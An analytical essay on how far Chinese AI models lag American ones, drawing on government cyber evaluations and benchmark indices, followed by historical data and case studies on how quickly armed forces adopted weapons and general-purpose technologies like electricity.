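These calculations are rough because only a few results were available within days of the announcement, and the estimated index score of 155.5 had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that this score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. On that evidence, Kimi K3 was a good model that arrived when the trend predicted, and most of the surprise came from the choice of index.

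Moonshot's own results were selective too. It reported 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber abilities.

### Cyber tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two open-weight models tested were Chinese and the closed ones were American, so it is close to a comparison between the two countries. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at a longer simulated exercise.

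On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched American models that were four months older. On the longer exercise, it matched one almost seven months older. UK AISI regards the longer exercise as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. In earlier tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it found lags of six to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a four-month lag in cyber and a six-month lag overall.

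The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a 41-task benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. On a 32-step exercise, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the strongest American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is especially uncertain because it comes from one benchmark.

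A four-month lag is compatible with a score less than half as high because American scores jumped in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched American models from before the jump, and UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon make the same jump. The backward lag (the time since American models reached the current Chinese score) can therefore stay short while the forward lag (the time Chinese models will take to reach the current American score) grows.

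The testers also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so the scores are closer to what a government with special access could get from them than to what an ordinary customer could.

More recent evidence suggests that some Chinese models have improved. In October, the South Korean reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that DeepSeek had ranked second in the world on a cybersecurity evaluation by Artificial Analysis. But a ranking doesn't show how far second place is behind first, and a different test can easily produce a different order.

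### Whether the lag has a trend

Both government testers found shorter lags for newer models. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, and UK AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Each tester used similar methods for both of its estimates, so these comparisons are better evidence of a trend than headlines that compare figures from different testers.

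The timing of the tests makes a trend hard to see. Suppose a country releases a new model every six months and is four months behind on each release day. Its lag grows by a month every month until it is ten months behind, then drops back to four with the next release. The lag averages seven months and has no long-term trend. Analysts who publish mainly after big Chinese releases will tend to find that the gap has just narrowed. China has several leading developers with different release schedules, which makes these swings smaller but doesn't remove them.

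A shorter lag in time can also coincide with a bigger gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 led Alibaba's Qwen3 by about 4 points in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro led Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by almost 8 in April 2026. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true gap may not have doubled. But a speed-up by the leader would produce this combination of a shorter lag and a bigger gap.

Most evidence from autumn 2026 comes from rankings and single tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points behind the best American model. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that V4.1 Flash narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then about two months old, on one test of programming and agent tasks. These results would fit a lag of a few months, but they cover too few abilities to establish one.

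Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead. New limits on computing power could push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

The lag has probably shortened by a month or two since 2025, though noise and timing could explain a change of that size. None of these measurements suggests that it has grown steadily since 2023, despite America's large lead in computing power. This is evidence against the simplest version of the compounding argument, in which a leader's advantage grows every year whatever its rivals do. It is weaker evidence about the period since late 2025, when AI may have begun to speed up American research substantially.

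### Unreleased models and interested testers

Public comparisons usually date a model from its release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its staff had been able to use a version since February 24. If American companies typically use their models internally for six weeks before release and Chinese companies for two, the real lag would be four weeks longer than the published one. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how long either side waits. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

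For military purposes, a government's access to models matters as much as their release dates. A government is further ahead than public tests suggest if it can use a company's internal models, but not if it has to wait for the public versions.

Most who publish comparisons have a stake in the result. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai want customers and investors. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the lag has been at most 14 months since 2023, and exaggerating the earlier lag would make the recovery look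 more impressive.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which writes the rules on chip exports. Either result could suit the department, since a large gap could show that the export controls are working and a small one could justify tighter controls. CAISI reduced the room for bias by committing to its tests in advance and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly. But outsiders can't check the private tests, which produced some of the largest gaps.

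### How capability crosses borders

The lag would probably be longer if each country had to discover everything for itself. Gan's model uses a single rate, δ, for all learning from the leader, but in practice countries learn through several channels that governments can restrict to different degrees.

Open-weight releases now transfer AI capability mainly from China to other countries. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, so Chinese developers had little to gain from it. American forces can download China's best open-weight models, but America's best models are closed, so Chinese forces can't do the same. If a Chinese developer took the lead and still published its weights, the United States could have the model within days.

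Downloading a model is much easier than using it on a large scale. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100 chips. Smaller models can be very cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a long test run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An army can also run an open-weight model on an isolated network, and the developer can't withdraw it later.

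**Published research.** American and Chinese developers learn from each other's work. DeepSeek, for example, published the training method behind its reasoning model, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released a technical report along with Kimi K3's weights. Rogelberg reports that Chinese work received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American work. Citations are a crude measure of usefulness, but they suggest that American developers have much to learn from Chinese papers.

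A developer can distill a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, or by using the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. That is far fewer than the trillions developers use for initial training, but it could be very useful for teaching a model to reason or use tools.

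How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber questions, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn little about them. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cyber than overall. If Z.ai relied on distillation as much as Kimi K3's developer did, this explanation would imply a longer lag in cyber.

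The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence. A person familiar with the project told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. If so, distillation was saving Z.ai a meaningful amount of time. But this is one anonymous account, and a developer that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame someone else.

Hired staff bring practical knowledge that never appears in papers. Rogelberg cites a Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers. About a quarter had studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. But almost all the researchers had studied or trained in China, so DeepSeek's success owed more to domestic education than to returning staff.

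Stolen weights would let a country run a frontier model immediately, without the cost of training it. The country would still need enough chips to use the model widely, and it couldn't learn from the weights alone how to build the next one. The lag in public test results is a poor guide to whether theft has happened, because an intelligence service would have no reason to submit a stolen model for testing.

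American companies and the US government can restrict distillation and theft more easily than published research or the movement of people. They cannot directly control whether Chinese developers keep publishing model weights.

### Other countries

No third country has recently matched China. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. That was roughly level with a Claude model from October 2024, but 4 points behind DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 and 12 points behind OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier. Google DeepMind is partly based in Britain but has an American parent. scaling01 argues that Europe has the money and talent to compete but hasn't seriously tried.

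Most armed forces will therefore have to rent American models or download open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Even a country with no AI industry can stay within about four months of the frontier this way if it has enough chips, so how quickly its forces adopt the models may matter far more than who built them.

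## Data on how fast countries have adopted weapons since 1816

A lag of a few months in AI models matters little if armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Records of military AI cover only a few years, but records of weapons adoption go back two centuries. Hariri and Wingender (2025) describe the fullest set, the Correlates of War Arms Technology Data, in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*. They recorded when nearly every state first used each of 29 weapons technologies between 1816 and 2023.

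### Choosing and coding the weapons

Hariri and Wingender considered only conventional weapons used for attack. They left out ships because landlocked countries have no use for them. They also left out ballistic missiles because their original aim was to study how governments repress their own people. That left small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, attack helicopters and armed drones.

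A new type within one of these categories got its own entry only if it greatly improved something measurable, such as range or rate of fire, and had come into widespread use. The breech-loading rifle, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, qualified because it fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader. Because weapons that never became widespread are excluded, the data probably overstate how fast a typical new weapon spreads. The version published in April 2026, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), has 31 technologies and adds ballistic missiles. The results below come from the 29-technology versions.

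For every state, technology and year, the data contain a 0 if the state didn't yet use the weapon, a 1 if it did, and a 9 if it had moved on to something better. Prototypes and manufacturers' samples don't count as use. For example, France's entry for breech-loading artillery changes from 0 to 1 in 1877, when it adopted its first effective model, and to 9 in 1898, when it adopted a field gun that absorbed its own recoil. Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources, including arms makers' sales records, old newspapers and declassified intelligence reports. Only 0.4% of the entries are missing, mostly for Latin America in the nineteenth century.

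The data don't record how many weapons each state had, because sources rarely give numbers for years before the twentieth century. A state with one tank in service counts as an adopter, just like a state with thousands.

Hariri and Wingender define a country's adoption lag as the time between a weapon's first adoption by any country and its adoption by that country. Germany's lag for recoil-absorbing artillery was six years, since France adopted it first, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904. "First-use lag" would be a more accurate name, because the lag ends when a military starts using a weapon, and routine use may come years later.

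### How long weapons took to spread

Prussia began issuing breech-loading rifles to its soldiers in 1848, and for 16 years only a few of its allies adopted them. Prussia then showed the rifle's effectiveness in battle by defeating Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states still lacked it. The rifle therefore reached half of all states between 16 and 22 years after Prussia first issued it.

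Recoil-absorbing artillery, early tanks and the first jet fighters followed the same S-shaped pattern, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a few stragglers, but none reached every state within 50 years. Hariri and Wingender think cost is one reason. Rifles are cheap, whereas a small country may go without tanks or jets and rely on its allies or its remoteness. There is no sign in these cases that weapons spread faster now than in the 1860s, though the comparison is biased against the later weapons because they cost more.

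Over the two centuries, first-use lags averaged five to ten years in Western Europe, Russia and the United States, and longer almost everywhere else. These averages depend on how one treats weapons that a country never adopted, which Hariri and Wingender count as lags of 50 years. Under this rule, a country that adopted three weapons after 10, 12 and 14 years and never adopted a fourth has an average lag of 21.5 years. Leaving out the fourth weapon lowers the average to 12.

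Even the most advanced countries have an average lag well above zero because no country was always first. Prussia, and later Germany, led for much of the nineteenth century and the United States for most of the twentieth. Tanks and fighters changed hands more often. The data's descriptions of each weapon show who introduced each generation:

| Tanks | Fighter aircraft since the 1930s |
|---|---|
| 1916, Britain | 1934, Soviet Union |
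| 1940, Soviet Union | 1944, Germany and Britain |
| 1948, Soviet Union | 1954, United States |
| 1960, United States | 1960, Soviet Union |
| 1980, West Germany | 1972, United States |
| | 2005, United States |

If a lead in weapons compounded, the same country should have kept introducing new generations first. Four countries introduced the five generations of tank. But the United States introduced the last two generations of fighter, both generations of attack helicopter (1967 and 1986) and the first armed drone, so leads may have begun to last longer as weapons grew more complex.

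A lag of a given length can matter more when new generations of a weapon appear quickly. A country that adopted second-generation jets ten years late, in 1964, got them four years after the third generation had appeared, whereas one that adopted fourth-generation jets ten years late, in 1982, got them 23 years before the fifth appeared. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a one-year delay could leave an army several models behind.

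### Why some countries adopted sooner

Hariri and Wingender tested five possible reasons for faster adoption. This table shows how many years sooner a country adopted a weapon when each condition held:

| Condition | Tested alone | Allowing for the other four | Also allowing for fixed differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
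| A neighbour adopted it within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median population, industry and military | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

*Statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Rich and powerful countries adopt sooner, but their wealth and power change slowly, so most of that effect disappears in the last column. War and well-armed neighbours still matter there. Fear may not explain all of the neighbours' effect, since an arms maker or an ally might supply a whole region at once. The analysis leaves out countries that never adopted a weapon, so it is better at explaining when countries adopt than whether they do.

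In 103 wars between states, attackers with more advanced weapons than their targets won 89% of the time, and attackers with less advanced weapons won 50%, counting draws as half a win. Adjusting for each side's population, industry and military resources reduces the difference from 39 percentage points to 29. Governments choose which wars to start, so some of the remaining difference may come from their skill at picking weak targets. The comparison is based only on which side had adopted more of the weapons, so it can't show whether a slightly newer version of the same weapon would have helped.

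### Comparison with civilian technology

Since at least 1850, countries outside the West have adopted weapons much faster than other new technology, according to Hariri and Wingender's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*. Using their data, Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports that the poorest countries in 2010 had adopted as many weapons technologies as the richest had in the 1960s, about 50 years earlier, but had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, nearly two centuries earlier. Income is a poor stand-in for technology, though, because a government can't import a productive economy the way it can import a tank.

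Part of the explanation is that a military usually has one buyer. When a ministry replaces its rifles, every soldier gets the new one, and armies like standard equipment because it simplifies training and supply. Russia adopted the Mosin–Nagant rifle in 1891 and had two million made within five years, enough for all its soldiers. But an American inventor had patented the first box magazine, the feature that made such rifles quick to fire, in 1879, so Russia took longer to decide on the rifle than to produce it.

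Copper sheathing, which protects a wooden hull from shipworm and weed, allows a closer comparison because warships and merchant ships could both use it. The British Navy Board ordered it for its largest warships in 1779, and by 1786 the whole Royal Navy had it. That year, only 3% of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it, and 30 years later only 18% did. Besides having a central buyer, the navy had more use for speed. Britain was at war until 1783, and a faster hull was worth more to a captain in battle than to many merchants.

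Civilian technology also faces more organised resistance than weapons do. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying explains half of the variation in how technologies spread. A railway threatens canal owners, who can ask the government to block it. New weapons also have opponents inside armed forces, but those opponents answer to the government buying the weapons.

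Not all the evidence points to faster military diffusion. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) studied patents held by organisations that serve the defence sector and found that military technologies diffused no faster or slower than civilian ones. This doesn't contradict Hariri and Wingender's arms data, because patents track technical knowledge while their data track purchases, and a country can buy a jet without learning how to build one.

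Comin and Hobijn's historical data also made it possible to estimate how long civilian technologies take to reach each country. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They often lack a record of when a country first used something, so they infer it from how use grows. A simplified version of their equation is

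y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention, D is the lag before the technology arrives, and the βs are constants. The last term rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens. For a technology invented in 1900, that term is growing four times as fast in 1950 in a country with a 40-year lag as in one with a 10-year lag. A country whose use is still climbing steeply therefore probably started late.

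The average adoption lag for civilian technologies is 41 years. It fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. The data overstate this fall, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 40 years. The 41-year average isn't directly comparable to the five to ten years for weapons in leading countries, because it includes poor countries and is measured from invention.

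Civilian data can show how much countries use a technology after it arrives, which the arms data leave out. Comin and Mestieri found that rich and poor countries had converged in how soon they got new technologies but diverged in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the newest technologies show signs of convergence. If the same is true of weapons, counting first use understates the gaps between armed forces.

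Countries catch up more slowly on measures that include how much they use a technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the gap between countries narrows by an average of 4% a year for a typical technology. At that rate, a gap halves in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

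### Whether rivalry speeds up adoption

Milner and Solstad argue that governments overcome domestic resistance to new technology when they feel threatened from abroad. They tested this on 20 mostly civilian technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They measured competition by how evenly states shared the world's population, industry and military resources, using

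concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where πᵢ is the share held by state i and n is the number of states. The result is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of ten states, where two hold 30% each and the other eight hold 5% each, it is 0.33. The actual figure ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

When concentration was one standard deviation below average, use of a typical technology grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, or about 72% over ten years instead of 52%. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Actual war between states had no clear effect. This is compatible with Hariri and Wingender's finding on war, because a government at war may buy new guns and put off building railways.

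Sweden's railways are their main example of how the pressure works. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for more than 25 years, and one objection was that trains might spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Sweden decided to build main lines at public expense. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

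The example makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how strong it is. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would raise the growth in use by less than half a percentage point a year. The statistical result is also weakened because all countries share the same concentration figure in any given year, so the 90,000 observations contain fewer than 200 years of variation in concentration. Something else that changed worldwide at the same times could explain part of the result. The relationship held when Milner and Solstad tried many other measures and controls, including the spread of democracy.

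Rivalry of this kind pushes every country to adopt faster, so it needn't widen gaps. If a follower uses a technology half as much as the leader, and growth in both countries' use rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, the follower's lag falls from about 16 years to 12. The theory doesn't clearly predict fast adoption today, because power is fairly concentrated when two countries dominate. Hariri and Wingender's results on threatening neighbours are probably a better guide to how the United States and China respond to each other.

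### Armed drones

Armed drones are the newest weapon in the arms data and the closest to AI. Hariri and Wingender date them to the American Predator in 1995, although the United States didn't arm the Predator until 2001. Measuring from 2001 would shorten every other country's lag by six years.

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, lists 633 international transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, between 1995 and September 2023. Africa received 33 transfers in the 25 years to 2019 and 51 in the less than four years after that. From 2018, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Those 40 are a little under a quarter of the states in the arms data, and the count excludes countries that bought earlier, bought from other sellers or built their own.

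The United States had armed drones first but made only 8% of those 69 sales, while Turkey made 65% and China 26%. American governments had held back exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit sales of missiles and large drones, and buyers went to other suppliers. American restrictions did little to stop the spread of armed drones because competitors could build cheap ones that were good enough. Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace, but open-weight models may spread in a similar way.

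Success in battle mattered for loitering munitions, as it had for the Prussian rifle. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Manufacturers introduced them in the late 1980s, but few countries took much interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenian forces in 2020. The war in Ukraine has since demonstrated them on a much larger scale. A military use of AI could likewise stay rare for years and then spread quickly after one convincing victory.

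The CNAS data count transfers rather than drones, so a gift of two drones and a sale of 200 each count as one transfer. The data also don't measure how well the recipients used the drones.

### Applying the data to AI

Hariri and Wingender exclude organisation, doctrine and any technology not designed to kill, such as radar. Their definition would leave out most military AI, including software that sorts drone footage or plans supply routes. AI would enter the data only as part of a weapon different enough to count as a new technology. The data also leave out skill, so a tank with a poorly trained crew counts as much as one with an expert crew.

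The advantage of a single buyer may be smaller for AI. A soldier does much the same job with a better rifle, so a ministry can complete the change by delivering enough rifles. A ministry can buy AI licences for everyone in a day, but each headquarters, workshop and intelligence unit then has to work out what to use AI for and whether to trust it. These decisions are more like the thousands made separately by merchant shipowners than the Navy Board's single order. Differences in what Horowitz calls adoption capacity would matter most while units are making them.

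Copying software costs almost nothing, unlike building another tank or jet, so first use of AI could spread faster than any weapon in the data. By this measure, an army that ran one model in one headquarters would count as an adopter, so two rivals could appear level even if one used AI in nearly all its units and the other in hardly any.

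## Case studies of how militaries adopted earlier technologies

Case studies, unlike data on first use, can show whether an army went on to use a weapon widely and well, though each covers only one or two technologies. They reach different conclusions about whether a technology like AI will narrow or widen the gaps between armed forces.

### Adoption capacity

Horowitz developed the theory of adoption capacity in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argued that an innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise extensively to use it. Technologies that also have civilian uses tend to cost a military less. According to a book review in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, Horowitz judges how easily an armed force can reorganise by how broadly it defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how recently a lost war or a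 change of regime disrupted it.

An expensive innovation favours countries that are already rich. An innovation that requires deep reorganisation gives the first country to master it a longer advantage, because rivals can buy the equipment much sooner than they can learn to use it. The need to reorganise can also hurt the leading power, whose senior officers made their careers in the old way of fighting.

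Three of the book's cases differ in both respects:

| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation | First use | Imitation | First mover's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Medium | Medium | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909; United States, 1910 | About 3 years |
| Aircraft carrier | High | High | Britain, 1918 | United States and Japan, 1922 | 4 years, but both had overtaken Britain by 1941 |
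| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949; Britain, 1952; France, 1960; China, 1964 | 4 years |

The first all-big-gun battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, had the firepower of two or three earlier ones and made every existing battle fleet obsolete, including Britain's own. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes that this helped newer naval powers such as Germany, which had fewer old ships to replace. By the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies were about equally accurate: 2.45% of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3% of German ones (Gilli and Gilli, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, 2019). But Britain had 28 of the new battleships at Jutland and Germany had 16. Britain lost its technological lead within a few years but kept its lead in numbers throughout the war.

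Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers because the American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw sooner that carriers could attack by themselves. Countries that adopted carriers later found it easier to get the ships than to learn to operate them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to develop that skill and failed. In 2018, Horowitz wrote that China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. China has since put a third carrier into service. Most navies have preferred to buy submarines and anti-ship missiles that threaten carriers, so a country that is behind doesn't always have to copy an innovation to reduce its value.

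Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, since an air force with heavy bombers already knows most of what it needs to deliver them. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, ended the American monopoly by testing its first bomb four years after the United States. The cost of a nuclear programme has fallen as more scientists have learned how to build a bomb, and a poor country can spread the spending over many years. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the gap between countries with them and those without has lasted 80 years. Many other countries could build them but rely on an alliance with the United States instead.

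### Electricity and submarines

None of these innovations is much like AI, which could be used in nearly every part of an armed force. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, therefore studied electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. They expected electricity to strengthen armed forces over decades, through many small uses and more productive industry. They also expected the forces with the best access to a strong civilian electrical industry to gain the most.

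People at the time mostly imagined electric weapons. In 1911, the magazine *Technical World* predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. In practice, armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. Even *Dreadnought*-type battleships relied on electrical communications and range finders to aim their guns at long distances.

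Electricity affected military power indirectly, through factories. Once each machine had its own electric motor, manufacturers could rearrange their plants for mass production. During the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity's contribution is hard to isolate, since the United States also had a much bigger economy.

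American factories didn't electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the incandescent light bulb. Ding and Dafoe found that armed forces were slow too:

| Use | Underlying advance | First introduced | First used in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Britain has a patchy global network, 1914 |
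| Radio in air forces | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | Some aircraft, 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffectively | Germany fully equips its air force, 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet has director firing, 1914 |
| Electric-powered guns in armies | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | American miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam War, 1960s | United States buys 10,000 miniguns during the Vietnam War |

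(Director firing means aiming and firing a ship's guns from one central position.)

Even the militaries that adopted electricity early did not use it widely until just before the First World War, nearly half a century after the first practical dynamos in 1866. One reason was that people whose jobs would change resisted it. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship. Skilled staff were also scarce. An electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but had to switch to alternating current after civilian utilities did, because a separate system became too expensive to maintain.

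But the length of electricity's delay depends heavily on the starting date. The British navy was firing guns electrically more than a decade before the 1888 motor that Ding and Dafoe list as the underlying advance, and no air force could have used radio in 1888 because aeroplanes did not yet exist. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with submarines, which spread from the American *Holland* in 1900 to all the leading navies by 1913. But naval radio took only 14 years to go from the first equipped fleet to what they count as widespread use, and submarines took 49 years if counted from 1864, when one first sank a warship. The long period over which important new uses kept appearing is better evidence that electricity was slow. Radar, for example, became a major military tool only in the Second World War.

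Ding and Dafoe test the role of civilian industry mainly by comparing Britain and Russia. Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russian firms depended on imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and couldn't replace them when the First World War cut off imports.

The Russian military had tried hard to make up for this by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising domestic companies. It succeeded in a few areas. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 it pioneered jamming enemy radio. But it couldn't equip and train the whole force. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could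 read detailed marching orders, and Germany captured 100,000 men.

Russia lagged less in submarines than in electrification, which suggests that neither poverty nor officers' dislike of new technology explains its slow electrification. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War and in 1912 launched the world's first submarine minelayer. Its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines there over the whole war. A submarine force needed only a small group of specialists, whereas electrification required people with electrical skills almost everywhere.

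The contrast is imperfect because Russia's submarines also suffered from its weak electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that the navy had depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines. Russia is also a poor stand-in for China, which has the world's second-strongest AI industry. Germany would be a closer match, since its electrical companies were among the best in the world. Yet British codebreakers still read its diplomatic messages during the war, including the Zimmermann telegram, which proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. A strong civilian industry may be necessary for using a general-purpose technology well, but it isn't sufficient.

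### Whether commercial AI narrows the gaps

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz uses the example of railways to support the idea that commercial AI could narrow the gaps between countries. Railways were militarily valuable, but companies built them all over the world to carry goods, so no country could keep an advantage for long. However, some valuable military uses of AI, such as an algorithm that coordinates a battle, may have no civilian equivalent. Even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, needs extra protection against hacking and jamming before soldiers can rely on it.

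Ding and Dafoe object that a general-purpose technology can spread quickly between countries without spreading quickly within their armed forces. An army can own a dynamo, for example, without using electricity widely. To use AI throughout its operations, an armed force needs many engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs, and most of them work in civilian companies. Even rich countries differ a lot in how widely they use general-purpose technologies. In the early 2000s, decades after the first personal computers, the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. If the leading military powers also have the best links to a strong AI industry, AI could reinforce their lead.

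Horowitz also thinks that how a military uses a technology matters more than whether it has access to it, which narrows the disagreement. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe could get railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its army quickly. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany won the Battle of France largely because it had a better idea of how to use them together.

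Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about the main obstacle to using AI well. He emphasises the armed force's own organisation, while they emphasise the industry outside it. A country with excellent AI companies and a rigid army would have an advantage across a wide range of uses under Ding and Dafoe's theory, but under Horowitz's it could waste much of that advantage.

Horowitz also expects the obstacles to vary from one use to another. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was comparatively easy to introduce because it didn't threaten any high-status job. Swarms of cheap drones are harder to introduce, because an air force run by fighter pilots would have to shift money and prestige away from fighters. Horowitz gives the example of the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy chose not to fund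 an armed successor and instead bought a refuelling drone to support its piloted aircraft.

Ding and Dafoe's argument implies that Russia will fall further behind, because it had hardly any civilian AI industry when they wrote. The implication for China is less clear, because China has such an industry but the outcome depends on how well its armed forces can draw on it. They cite a 2013 book that found weak links between China's military and its civilian information technology sector, but that evidence is now old. Ding's later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI skills throughout its economy. As a review in Asia Policy (2025) points out, this conclusion depends on AI being a general-purpose technology.

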